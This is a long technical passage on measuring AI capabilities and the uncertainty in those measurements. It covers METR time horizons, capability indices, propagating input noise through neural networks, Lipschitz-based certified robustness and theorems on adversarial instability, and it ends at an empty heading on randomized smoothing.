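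On this rough calculation, GPT-5 is certainly ahead of the GPT-4 version of November 2023, whose horizon was 3.6 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5's lead over GPT-5, a factor of 1.5, is too small to establish the order from their horizons alone. METR gives a separate interval for each model, so to compare the two directly, an analyst would have to resample the same tasks for both and look at the ratio of their horizons. In a January post published by METR (2026), one of the original paper's main authors says it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

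Estimates of long-run growth are much more secure. The horizon doubled nearly 12 times between GPT-2, at 2 seconds, and o3, at 110 minutes in the original paper. If o3's true horizon were only half the estimate, there would still be nearly 11 doublings, and the average doubling time would be about 9% longer. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't affect the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 207 days since 2019, with an interval from 166 to 240 days. The trend also appears outside METR's own tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that horizons for science questions, competition mathematics and software were doubling every two to six months.

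Claims about a recent change of pace are weaker because they rest on fewer doublings. Only 1.4 doublings separate o3 and Claude Opus 4.5, so a twofold error in either horizon could remove most of the apparent progress. Such an error may not cancel out, because overestimating the length of the longest tasks would inflate the horizons of the newest models but not those of older ones. When METR changed its task suite in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, its estimate for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, and the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Some acceleration since 2024 seems likely, since both suites give shorter doubling times for the later period, but its size depends on the tasks. Lee is right to be cautious about the jump at Claude Opus 4.6, whose interval includes the estimates for several earlier models.

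### Longer tasks and different tasks

Kwa and colleagues extrapolated the trend to a horizon of one month, or 167 working hours, and got dates between mid-2028 and mid-2031. This extrapolation assumes both that growth continues at a similar rate and that a month-long task is harder than a day-long one in the same way that a day-long task is harder than an hour-long one. METR's January post notes that all the tasks in the suite are self-contained, whereas most month-long human projects involve collaboration.

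Small differences in the assumed trend then lead to very different dates. The same post describes a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project in which each successive doubling can be easier or harder than the last. Changing the parameter that controls this moves the predicted arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2050. Forecasters have little data on the parameter, so the spread of dates mainly reflects their assumptions about it.

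METR extended its time horizon measurements in November with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The new tasks should reduce the dependence on extrapolation, but their lengths are also estimates, and errors in them will carry through the fit as before.

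A horizon also applies only to the kind of task it was measured on. METR's January post reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer visually than for software and research tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents succeeded at 46% of its internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. A logistic curve through these two figures crosses 50% at a little over two hours, well below the 11.3 hours that METR estimated for GPT-5.6 Sol on METR's suite under its strictest rule. The comparison is rough because OpenAI's success rates and task lengths are both estimates, but sampling error is unlikely to explain most of a gap that size. Real research tasks are often less clearly defined than test tasks, and Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on the messier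 tasks in their suite.

### Capability indices

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale for comparing models over time. Such an index usually estimates the models' abilities and the benchmarks' difficulties together, much as a mixed model does. Adding a benchmark, or correcting one as Epoch AI did with FrontierMath, can therefore change a model's score on the index even if nobody has retested the model. METR fits each model separately against the time humans take on the tasks, so adding a model doesn't change the older horizons, but switching to a new task suite does. For both measures, readers should compare only values from the same edition.

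Comparing growth rates on an index also requires assuming that one point means the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* is a commentary on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It reports that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3. Stretching the upper part of the scale would change this ratio without changing the order of the models, and resampling the data would not reveal the problem. Outsiders also cannot fully check METR's conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

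Some analysts then convert index values into time horizons. Errors in the benchmarks pass through two fitted relationships, and the second often has to extrapolate beyond the longest tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay of November 2026, compares converted 80% horizons with internal data on real work at OpenAI and Google. The converted horizons were 33 and 41 times as long. Part of the gap must come from the difference between test tasks and real ones, so it doesn't measure the conversion error alone. The converted figures are still a poor guide to how long a task those companies could safely leave to an agent.

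## How can uncertain inputs be propagated through a neural network?

The corrections and curves so far had two or three estimated parameters. A neural network is also a formula, but it has thousands to billions of parameters and computes its output in layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers called weights, adds another fixed number, and applies a simple function to the total. A common function is ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

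Propagating uncertain inputs through a neural network means finding the distribution of its outputs from a distribution of its inputs, with the weights held fixed. An evaluator faces this problem when a robot has noisy motion sensors, when a camera produces blurred or grainy images, or when a neural grader relies on uncertain numerical features of a text, such as its estimated reading level. The output distribution describes how much the output varies, not whether it is correct. For example, a network that labels every image "cat" has no output uncertainty, even though it mislabels every image of anything else.

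Analysts can sometimes compute a small network's output distribution exactly. For networks in general, Kuang and Lin (2026) note in *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks* that this problem is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves it efficiently. Analysts therefore use approximations or bounds.

### Linearising the network

First-order propagation works for networks too. The analyst runs the network on the average input and computes the Jacobian J, a table of the slope of every output with respect to every input. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, which lists their variances and covariances, then the covariance matrix of the outputs is approximately

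J Σ Jᵀ.

This is the earlier variance formula, written for many outputs at once. *Uncertainty Quantification via Stable Distribution Propagation* (Petersen, Mishra and colleagues, 2024) states that computing J takes about as much computation as running the network once per input or once per output, whichever is fewer, so an image classifier with ten classes needs about ten runs.

In *Uncertainty Propagation in Deep Neural Networks Using Extended Kalman Filtering*, Titensky, Jananthan and Kepner (2018) calculate the covariance one layer at a time with the extended Kalman filter, a method engineers developed for tracking changing systems. The result is the same as from linearising the whole network, because multiplying the slopes of successive layers gives J. They tested this on an image of a handwritten 9, assuming noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 in each of its 784 pixels, on a brightness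 scale from 0 to 1. The network had five hidden layers (layers between the input and the output) of 256 units each. The calculated standard deviations were very similar to those from 5,000 random samples, but the test used only one image with little noise.

Titensky and colleagues also add a term at each layer for the network's own error, and in their experiment this term had a much larger effect than the input noise. They estimate it from how much the layer's values vary across 10,000 different images. Those values would vary even in a network that made no mistakes, so the term is a doubtful measure of error.

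Linearisation fails when the network curves within the range of the noise. Suppose a grader combines text features into a total z and passes an answer with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). For one answer, the uncertain features give z a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. Linearisation estimates the average pass probability by its value at z = 1, which is 73.1%, but the actual average over the distribution of z is 69.7%. If every answer in a test were like this one, the linearised score would be 3.4 percentage points too high, and adding questions would not reduce the error.

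A ReLU unit has a sharp corner at zero. If its input is normal with mean zero and standard deviation σ, half the outputs are zero and the rest are positive. The mean output is σ/√(2π), about 0.40σ. The mean squared output is σ²/2, so the variance is σ²/2 − σ²/(2π), about 0.34σ². Linearisation gives a mean of zero and a variance that depends on the slope the analyst chooses at the corner. The variance is σ² under the rule in Petersen and colleagues and zero under the one in Titensky and colleagues.

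### Passing means and covariances through the layers

Moment matching gets the ReLU example right. The analyst assumes that a layer's inputs are normal, calculates the correct mean and covariance of its outputs, and then treats these outputs as normal inputs to the next layer. For a ReLU unit whose input has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the mean output is

μ · Φ(μ/σ) + σ · φ(μ/σ),

where φ is the standard normal curve and Φ is the area under it to the left of a point. Kuang and Lin derive exact formulas for the covariances as well, for ReLU and four other functions. If the inputs are normal and the network has one hidden layer, the resulting mean and covariance are exact. *Uncertainty propagation through trained multi-layer perceptrons* (2026) also gives exact formulas for the mean and variance in the one-layer ReLU case.

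The analyst has to update a covariance matrix at every layer, and a layer of 1,000 units has a matrix with a million entries. Many earlier methods save this work by treating the units in a layer as independent, which can cause large errors. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) always equals x. If x has a variance of 1, each unit has a variance of 0.34, so assuming independence gives the difference a variance of 0.68 instead of 1. The two units are never positive at the same time, so their covariance is −0.16, which adds 0.32 to the variance of the difference.

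Assuming independence can also make the calculated variance almost vanish. In an example from Kuang and Lin, many hidden units copy x, which has variance 1, and the output averages them. The output equals x, so its variance is also 1, but with 100 copies the independence assumption gives 0.01. This is the same mistake as treating 20 attempts at one task as 20 independent tasks.

Moment matching can still fail when it includes all the covariances, because the outputs of a layer may be far from normally distributed. Suppose a unit outputs 0 or 2 with equal probability, so its mean and standard deviation are both 1. The next unit switches on only if this output exceeds 3, which never happens. Moment matching replaces the two possible values with a normal distribution that has the same mean and standard deviation, so it predicts that the next unit switches on about 2.3% of the time.

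Petersen and colleagues prove that, for a single ReLU unit, linearisation gives the normal distribution that overlaps most with the true one. When the input has mean zero, however, its overlap is only slightly larger than that of moment matching (50% versus 46%). Linearisation also gets the mean wrong by 0.40σ in this case, while moment matching gets it exactly right. An evaluator who wants an average score needs the correct mean more than a slightly larger overlap.

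### Sigma points and random samples

An analyst who can run a network but cannot see its weights can use sigma points. These are sample inputs around the mean, with positions and importance weights chosen to reproduce the mean and covariance of the input distribution. The analyst runs the network on each point and calculates the weighted mean and covariance of the outputs. The number of runs must be at least one more than the number of values in each input, so the 784-pixel handwritten digit needs at least 785.

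For the ReLU unit with an input centred on zero, a standard choice is the point 0 with weight 2/3, and the points −1.73σ and 1.73σ with weight 1/6 each. These points give an estimated mean of 0.29σ and variance of 0.42σ², compared with the true values of 0.40σ and 0.34σ². Fixed points can also miss all of a function's variation. With σ = 1, the function sin(πx/√3) is zero at all three points, so the estimated variance is zero, but the true variance is about 0.5. Kuang and Lin show that any symmetrical set of three points can fail in this way for a similar function.

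Monte Carlo samples avoid this problem because their positions are random, not fixed in advance. Kuang and Lin object that sampling takes a lot of computation and scales poorly with the number of inputs. Scaling can be a problem if the variance of the output grows with the number of inputs, but a mark between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 1/4, however many inputs the network has.

### Enclosing every possible output

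Interval arithmetic gives a range that is guaranteed to contain the network's output, provided each input lies within its stated range. The analyst sets the input ranges and then calculates lower and upper bounds for each unit, layer by layer. The final range is often too wide because the calculation ignores how the units' values depend on each other. For example, when x is between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) ranges from 0 to 1, since at least one of the two units is always zero. Interval arithmetic gives a range of 0 to 2 because it adds the separate ranges of the two units, which are both 0 to 1.

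The excess width can grow quickly with depth. Suppose one layer turns a and b into a + b and a − b, and the next layer takes half the sum and half the difference of those, which gives back a and b. If a and b both start between −1 and 1, the calculated range for each after two layers is −2 to 2. After ten such pairs of layers it is −1,024 to 1,024, although the true range is still −1 to 1.

Splitting the input range into pieces gives tighter bounds. In the ReLU example, splitting the range of x at zero gives the exact answer. But splitting the range of each of 784 pixels in two would create 2⁷⁸⁴ cases.

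Normally distributed noise is unbounded, so the analyst also has to choose a cut-off. With 784 independent pixels and a cut-off at four standard deviations, there is about a 5% chance that at least one pixel falls outside its range. The guarantee on the output then holds with a probability of about 95%.

| Method | Cost | Main assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linearisation | About one run per input or per output, whichever is fewer | The network is nearly straight over the spread of the inputs | Estimate |
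| Moment matching with covariances | A covariance matrix for every layer | Each layer receives roughly normal inputs | Estimate; exact mean and covariance for one hidden layer with normal inputs |
| Moment matching with independent units | About two runs | Normal inputs, and no correlation within a layer | Estimate |
| Sigma points | At least one run more than the number of inputs | The chosen points capture the shape of the network | Estimate |
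| Random samples | One run per sample | The samples come from the right distribution | Estimate with a standard error |
| Interval arithmetic | About two runs | Every input stays within its range | Guarantee, often very wide |

### How accurate are the estimates on real networks?

Researchers usually test the methods that need less computation against a large random sample. Daruna, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty Propagation through Trained Deep Neural Networks Using Factor Graphs*, used 500 test cases for each type of noise. They tested a four-layer network that recognises handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and ResNet-18, a larger network that sorts small photographs into ten classes (CIFAR-10). They also adapted ResNet-18 to estimate a robot's movement from its motion sensors, and measured the real sensor noise by comparing the readings with a motion-capture system.

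Their own method uses a factor graph, a diagram of uncertain quantities and the relations between them. A graph with every layer of ResNet-18 required too much computation, so they kept only the input and output. The method combines the network's slopes with four input samples and solves for the values that best fit all of them. The table shows the distance between each method's covariance matrix and the one from random sampling, so lower numbers are better. The image results are for the stronger noise, and distances are comparable only within a row.

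| Test | Sigma points | Linearisation | Factor graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits with noise | 0.029 | 0.0050 | 0.0041 |
| Digits with noise and blur | 0.075 | 0.066 | 0.0021 |
| Photographs with noise | 45 | 1.0 | 0.42 |
| Photographs with noise and blur | 10.6 | 0.50 | 0.029 |
| Robot's motion sensors | 0.38 | 0.033 | 0.004 |

Linearisation beat sigma points in every test, even though it uses less information about the network away from the average input. The factor graph was only slightly better than linearisation on digits without blur, but its distance was about 30 times smaller with blur, which correlates the errors in neighbouring pixels. These distances compare only covariances, so a method could do well on them and still get the mean wrong, as linearisation does for a ReLU unit at zero.

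Petersen and colleagues compared whole distributions on a small network with four ReLU layers that classifies iris flowers. With an input standard deviation of 0.1, the linearised distribution had a 98% overlap with the true one. Methods that treated units as independent had an overlap of about 25%, and a normal distribution fitted to 100 random samples had 81%. With very large input noise, linearisation's overlap fell to 68%.

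They also linearised ResNet-18 on 500 photographs. The total variation distance between the predicted and sampled class probabilities (the largest difference in the probability of any set of classes) was 0.0007 with noise of 0.01 and 0.037 with noise of 0.1. Moment matching that treated units as independent gave 0.021 and 0.044. This doesn't settle the dispute with Kuang and Lin, because moment matching with covariances was too computationally demanding to include. Linearisation took about 25 times as long as ordinary processing.

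Kuang and Lin included all the covariances and tested 36 kinds of small network. They compared each method's estimated output distribution with the normal distribution that has the correct mean and covariance, and measured the error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. With large input variance, the median error of linearisation was 340 times that of moment matching. They did not test large networks, and their formulas do not cover softmax, the function that turns a network's final scores into probabilities. Language models also use softmax in attention, the mechanism that combines information from different words.

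Diamzon and Venturi (2025), in *Uncertainty propagation in feed-forward neural network models*, report that linearisation remains accurate even for large disturbances. They compared it with 100,000 random samples on networks with 31 inputs, 1 to 20 layers of 64 units, and a ReLU variant with a slope of 0.01 below zero. For the harder of two tasks, the predicted distributions began to deviate slightly from the sampled ones once the noise in each input reached ±1, but the means and covariances stayed close. At ±1.5, one correlation between outputs was −0.77 by linearisation and −0.73 by sampling.

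Diamzon and Venturi attribute this accuracy to errors that tend to cancel as they pass through the layers. The choice of task probably helped too, because the networks had learned to approximate smooth formulas, one of them linear, and a network that has learned a linear formula should be nearly linear. An image classifier that switches abruptly between classes is a harder case, and the photograph results above are a better guide to it.

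*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026), from the Alignment Research Center, presents a method that tracks cumulants, a series of numbers that describe the shape of a distribution. The first is the mean and the second is the variance. All higher cumulants are zero for a normal distribution, so they measure the departures from normality that moment matching ignores. On networks with 256 units per layer and two hidden layers, the best versions of the method had a mean squared error about 1,000 times smaller than sampling with the same amount of computation. With four hidden layers, the error was 10 to 100 times smaller. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

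These tests used networks with random weights and inputs drawn from a known normal distribution. Training gives the weights a structure that the theory does not cover, and Wu and colleagues list trained networks and inputs known only through examples as open problems. The result shows that sampling is not always the most efficient choice, but it does not yet give evaluators a better way to test a trained model. ResNet-18, with about 11 million weights, is still the largest network in any of these experiments.

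### Guaranteed bounds on the whole distribution

Interval arithmetic gives a lower and an upper limit on the output but no probabilities for the values in between. *Exact Upper and Lower Bounds for the Output Distribution of Neural Networks* (Kofnov, Kapla and colleagues, 2025) gives bounds on the probability that the output is below any chosen value. The method divides a ReLU network's input space into regions where the output is a linear function of the inputs.

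The calculation has three steps:

1. If the network uses other functions, the analyst builds two ReLU networks, one that always lies above it and one that always lies below.
2. The analyst divides the input space into the regions where these networks are linear, and encloses the input distribution between simple upper and lower curves in each region.
3. For a chosen output value, the analyst adds up the probability of all the inputs that lead to a lower output, once with the upper curves and once with the lower ones.

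Using more, smaller pieces brings the two bounds as close together as the analyst wants. Kofnov and colleagues tested the method on small networks with one to three uncertain inputs. On a diabetes dataset, with layers of 32, 16 and 8 units and noise in one input, the bounds were 0.013 apart on average.

They also ran 100 million random samples, and on average the sampled estimate fell outside the bounds at 7 of 20 test points. The paper explains that the bounds are extremely tight where the distribution is flat, so even a tiny random error can cross them. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality gives a band around the sampled estimate that contains the whole distribution with 95% probability. For 100 million samples, the band extends only 0.00014 on either side, which makes it about a fiftieth as wide as the average gap between the guaranteed bounds. Its width doesn't depend on the size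 of the network. The guaranteed bounds are therefore worth computing mainly when a 5% chance of error is unacceptable.

The amount of computation also rises steeply with the number of uncertain inputs. In the worst case, the number of regions grows like the width of the widest layer raised to the number of uncertain inputs times the number of layers. For the diabetes network, this gives about 33,000 regions with one uncertain input and about 10⁴⁵ with ten. Kofnov and colleagues leave larger networks to future work.

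A related problem is to find all the inputs that lead to a given output, such as a dangerous steering command. Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, point out that exact methods cannot scale because the problem is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical puzzle. They instead use randomly built decision trees to propose regions of input space, then check those regions with further samples, which gives statistical guarantees rather than absolute ones.

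### Why text resists these methods

All the methods except sampling rely on inputs that can vary by small amounts, such as the brightness of a pixel. The words in a prompt cannot vary in this way. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, but adding normally distributed noise to those numbers would not represent the different ways users phrase a question, because most of the resulting points would not correspond to any token.

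The output is also discrete. Suppose a model answers "yes" whenever its score for "yes" is higher than its score for "no", and input noise gives the difference between the scores a normal distribution with mean 0.1 and standard deviation 1. The model then answers "yes" 54% of the time. But the answer changes only where the difference crosses zero, so its slope at the average input is zero. Linearisation therefore predicts "yes" every time, with no variance.

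When a model writes a longer answer, each token it picks becomes part of its next input. Uncertainty can be propagated through this kind of feedback in some systems. Adams and Venturi (2026), in *Uncertainty propagation in auto-regressive random neural network models*, study networks that predict a physical system one step at a time and take each prediction as the next input. They track how uncertainty in the system's state becomes correlated with uncertainty in the weights. Their results were accurate until the systems, including a simple model of atmospheric convection, became unpredictable. The states in these systems are continuous, so a small error usually stays small for a while. In text, a small error can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, and this can send the answer in a different direction from the first word.

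Tracking every possible answer is not feasible either, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ sequences of 100 tokens. A mean and covariance cannot summarise the possible answers, because the average of two answers is not an answer. One-token answers are an exception, because Miller's method of recording the probability of the correct option needs no sampling.

In other cases the evaluator has to sample, as an ordinary evaluation already does. The questions are random inputs, the system and the grader turn them into marks, and the score is a Monte Carlo estimate of the average mark. The other methods can still help with numerical parts of the process. For example, if a small neural grader uses uncertain text features, the evaluator can sample the questions and answers, then use moment matching to propagate the uncertainty in the features to each mark.

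## When does smoothness give a usable bound?

To bound a system's error on a specific untested input, an analyst needs a limit on how much the output can change between that input and a tested one. Engineers who run simulations often know a similar limit, so they can estimate an error from only two runs.

### Richardson extrapolation

A simulation of air flow divides space into a grid of cells, and its result approaches the exact solution of the equations as the cells shrink. With a second-order method, the error is roughly proportional to the square of the cell width h. Suppose one run gives 0.90 and another, with cells half as wide, gives 0.96. Write f₀ for the value that the results approach and c for an unknown constant. Then

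0.90 = f₀ + 4ch² and 0.96 = f₀ + ch².

Subtracting one equation from the other gives 3ch² = −0.06, so the finer result is about 0.02 too low and f₀ is about 0.98.

This method, Richardson extrapolation, assumes that the result depends on h smoothly enough to be written as a power series. Phillips and Roy (2014) stress that the grid must also be fine enough for the first term of the error to dominate. According to *Examining Spatial (Grid) Convergence*, an NPARC Alliance tutorial on a NASA website, the method is invalid around shock waves, where the pressure jumps.

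A third grid shows whether the error shrinks at the assumed rate. In the tutorial's example, an air intake, three successively finer grids gave 0.96178, 0.96854 and 0.97050. With a second-order method, the change should become four times smaller each time the grid spacing is halved, but here the second change is only 3.4 times smaller than the first. The observed rate gives an estimated error of 0.0008 for the finest result, which the tutorial multiplies by a safety factor of 1.25. With only two grids, it recommends a factor of 3, which would raise the 0.02 above to 0.06.

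The tutorial then checks that the grids are fine enough by comparing the error estimates from the two pairs of grids, and gets a ratio of 1.002, where 1 is ideal. This check is circular because the convergence rate was calculated from the same three results, which makes the ratio equal the finest result divided by the middle one, however coarse the grids are. A result from a fourth grid would allow an independent check.

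An evaluator can't extrapolate in this way from scores on a 100-question test and a 400-question test. The errors in those scores come from the random sampling of questions and can have either sign, so the remaining error can't be determined from the difference between the scores.

### From a tested input to its neighbours

For a function F of an input x, the usual measure of smoothness is the Lipschitz constant, the smallest number L for which

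|F(x) − F(x′)| ≤ L · (distance between x and x′)

for every pair of inputs. In the surveyor's meadow, suppose the ground is 100 metres above sea level at both posts, which stand ten metres apart. If the ground never rises or falls by more than 0.3 metres per metre, the height halfway between them is between 98.5 and 101.5 metres. If there could be a quarry with a slope of 10, the same two readings allow any height from 50 to 150 metres.

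The same inequality extends a neural network's test result to nearby inputs. Suppose a network estimates the distance to an obstacle from a camera image, and its estimate on one test image is wrong by 0.2 metres. If the network's Lipschitz constant is 3, its estimate on an image 0.1 units away differs from the first estimate by at most 0.3 metres. If the true distance is the same in both images, the error on the new image is at most 0.5 metres.

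Right-or-wrong marks do not change gradually. An image classifier computes a score for each class and picks the highest, so its answer jumps from "cat" to "dog" where the two scores cross, even if the scores are smooth. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that a function with a Lipschitz constant cannot jump, so no classifier with more than one possible answer has one. They apply the Lipschitz inequality to the scores instead.

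The margin, which is the gap between the top two scores, then limits how far away the nearest jump can be. Changing the input by a distance r moves the list of scores by at most Lr. The gap closes fastest if the top score falls and the second rises by the same amount a, in which case a√2 = Lr and the gap shrinks by 2a, or √2 · Lr. The answer therefore cannot change within a radius of

r = margin/(√2 · L).

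If the scores are 4.0 for "cat" and 1.2 for "dog", and the Lipschitz constant is 1, the radius is 1.98. When pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1, turning one black pixel white changes the image by a distance of 1, as does changing 1,000 pixels by about 3% of the brightness range each.

The radius depends only on the ratio of the margin to the constant. Dividing all the scores by 10 reduces a constant of 10 to 1, but it also shrinks the margins tenfold, so every radius stays the same. Developers of such networks therefore train them for large margins as well as a small constant.

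The radius guarantees that the network's answer is stable, but that answer may be wrong. Researchers summarize the results as certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly with a guaranteed radius of at least a chosen size. Because this is an average over test images, an evaluator who drew them at random can put an ordinary confidence interval around it.

Certified accuracy is a poor guide to accuracy on new photographs. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 brightness values. If the values in two unrelated photographs typically differ by 0.3, the Euclidean distance between the photographs is about 116. A certified radius of 1 or 2 therefore covers only slightly altered copies of a test image. A later section considers how many tests it would take to cover the images in between.

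### Bounding the constant of a network

When one function feeds into another, the Lipschitz constant of the whole is at most the product of the two constants. A layer's weights form a matrix, and the matrix's constant is its norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch an input. ReLU has a constant of 1. A network with ten layers of norm 3 therefore has a constant of at most 3¹⁰, or 59,049. With the margin of 2.8 from the cat example, the guaranteed radius is about 0.00003.

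The true constant may be far smaller than the product of the layer norms, because one layer may shrink the direction that the previous layer stretches most. For example, suppose the first layer multiplies one coordinate by 3 and divides another by 3, the second layer does the reverse, and this pair repeats five times. All ten layers have norm 3, but together they return the original input, so the true constant is 1.

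The product of the layer norms can also be exact, even where interval arithmetic gives far too wide a range. In the earlier network of repeated sums and differences, the layers have norms of √2 and 1/√2, so each pair contributes a factor of 1.

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant would remove the slack, but Virmaux and Scaman (2018) proved in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* that this is NP-hard even for a two-layer ReLU network. Jordan and Dimakis (2020) showed in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can guarantee even a close estimate. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that for three-layer networks, estimating the constant within some fixed factor is also NP-hard.

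These results concern the worst case over all networks, so a particular network may be easier. Developers can also build networks for which the product is close to exact. If every weight matrix only rotates or reflects its input, no layer stretches anything, and the product is 1.

### Transformers

Language models are usually transformers, which rely on attention. For each token, attention takes a weighted average over all the tokens, with weights that depend on products of the tokens' values. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim et al., 2020) proves that the standard form of attention has no Lipschitz constant.

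An example with three tokens shows why. Their values are 0, 10 and −10, and each has a weight proportional to e raised to the product of its value and the first token's value. The first token is 0, so the weights are equal and the weighted average of the values is 0. If the first token increases slightly, weight shifts from −10 towards 10, and the average initially rises 67 times as fast as the token. With 100 and −100 in place of 10 and −10, it rises 6,667 times as fast. This rate has no upper limit because it grows with the square of the spread of the values.

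*Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) argues that the lack of a global Lipschitz constant is not a major limitation in practice, because real inputs are bounded. Bounded inputs do give a finite bound, but it can still be too large to use. According to *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), the bound for attention grows with the length of the text and the size of the inputs.

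In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) measured how much performance transformers lose when their Lipschitz bound is kept small. They trained networks with 145 million parameters to predict the next token in internet text. They modified the attention, limited the norm of every weight matrix throughout training, and calculated a bound for the whole network.

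| Network | Upper bound on the Lipschitz constant | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Norms limited to 1 | 10 | 21.2% |
| Norms limited to 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% |
| Norms limited to 16, with four times as much training text | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% |
| Unconstrained baseline | None | 39.4% |

With a margin of 10 and a bound of 10²⁶⁴, the guaranteed radius would be about 10⁻²⁶³. Ordinary 32-bit floating-point arithmetic cannot represent a positive number below about 10⁻⁴⁵, so this guarantee covers only the tested input.

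The bound is probably very loose. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest value inside the constrained network was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline. The network therefore stays far from its worst case on ordinary text, but unusual text could bring it closer. Small constants also reduce performance less on easier tasks. On Shakespeare's writing, a much smaller transformer with a constant below 2 reached 60% accuracy and predicted the text better than a published baseline, though Newhouse and colleagues caution that this baseline may not have been carefully tuned.

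Results for images are better. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) describes a network with 2 billion parameters and a Lipschitz constant of 1. Instead of using attention, it mixes information between neighbouring parts of the image by shifting values sideways, which doesn't increase the distance between inputs. On ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, it classified 57.0% correctly, and its certified accuracy was 41.2% at a radius of 0.14. A version trained for a radius of 1 had an ordinary accuracy of 41.0% and a certified accuracy of 22.4%.

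*Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) describes attention designs with a Lipschitz constant of 1. But in October 2026, Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, the older type of image classifier.

Even a better bound might be of little use for text, because replacing one token with another moves the network's input by a fixed distance. If the guaranteed radius is shorter than the distance to the nearest other token, the bound covers only the prompt the evaluator has already tested.

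### Is instability inevitable?

Attacks show that many networks are unstable, which a loose bound alone doesn't prove. In one example, a network correctly classified a photograph of a peacock, then classified it as a scorpion after a change too small to see. *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability* (Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin) reviews twelve theoretical results on whether such changes must exist.

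The simplest example is a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose an image has 784 pixels, every weight is 0.1 or −0.1, and an attacker may change each pixel by 0.05. An attacker who matches the sign of each change to the sign of its weight moves the total by 784 × 0.1 × 0.05, or about 3.9. If the signs are random, most of the changes cancel, and the total typically moves by only 0.14. The attack's effect is 28 times as large, a factor equal to the square root of the number of pixels. An evaluator who tests a system only with random noise can miss this weakness.

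Other results cover more complicated classifiers. In the table, n is the number of values in an input.

| Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Any classifier, with data that are not too concentrated | Most inputs are close to one that the classifier puts in a different class, relative to the size of n |
| Two classes that lie on concentric spheres, and any classifier that misclassifies a small constant share of one sphere | An average point is within a distance of about 1/√n from an error |
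| A ReLU network with random weights, and any input | For large n, a small change that alters the class very probably exists |
| Any classifier, with data from one specially constructed distribution | For large n, high accuracy makes the classifier vulnerable |
| Networks of a fixed size, with data constructed for that size | Every accurate network of that size is unstable, but a larger network can be accurate and stable |

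Several of the proofs rely on the fact that, in high-dimensional space, most points can lie close to a class boundary. For example, random points on a sphere of radius 1 can be divided into two classes, one per hemisphere, by the sign of their first coordinate. The squares of a point's n coordinates add up to 1, so the square of the first averages 1/n, and a typical point lies only about 1/√n from the equator. With 150,528 coordinates, that distance is about 0.0026, while two random points are about 1.4 apart. A tiny step can therefore change the class of almost any point.

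This illustration is flawed as an account of AI errors because a step across the equator also changes the correct answer, so a classifier that switches there has made no mistake. The altered peacock is still a peacock, so a classifier that changes its label is wrong. The result about concentric spheres is more relevant because a small step does not take a point from one sphere to the other, so the correct answer stays the same.

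It is much less clear whether trained systems meet the premises. Photographs are neither random points on a sphere nor specially constructed, and trained weights are not random. Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2021), in *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI*, state that any training procedure with a fixed architecture will give networks that are either inaccurate or unstable. But as the survey describes the theorem, it shows that for each architecture there is some problem where this happens, and it does not show that classifying photographs is such a problem.

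The theorems are also compatible with the certificates above. Changes in the theorems are usually expressed relative to the length of the input. A photograph with n = 150,528 values and a typical brightness of 0.5 has a length of 194, and dividing that by √n gives 0.5. The certified radii of 0.14 and 1 are of the same order, so whether a useful guarantee is possible depends on the exact constants in the theorems.

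Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin acknowledge a gap between the rigorous results and practical computation, and they cover only image classifiers. They conclude, more modestly, that the theory plausibly explains the instability seen in practice, and this conclusion is well supported. An evaluator should expect a trained classifier to have this instability until someone shows otherwise, but can't cite these theorems as proof that a particular system has it.

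### Randomized smoothing

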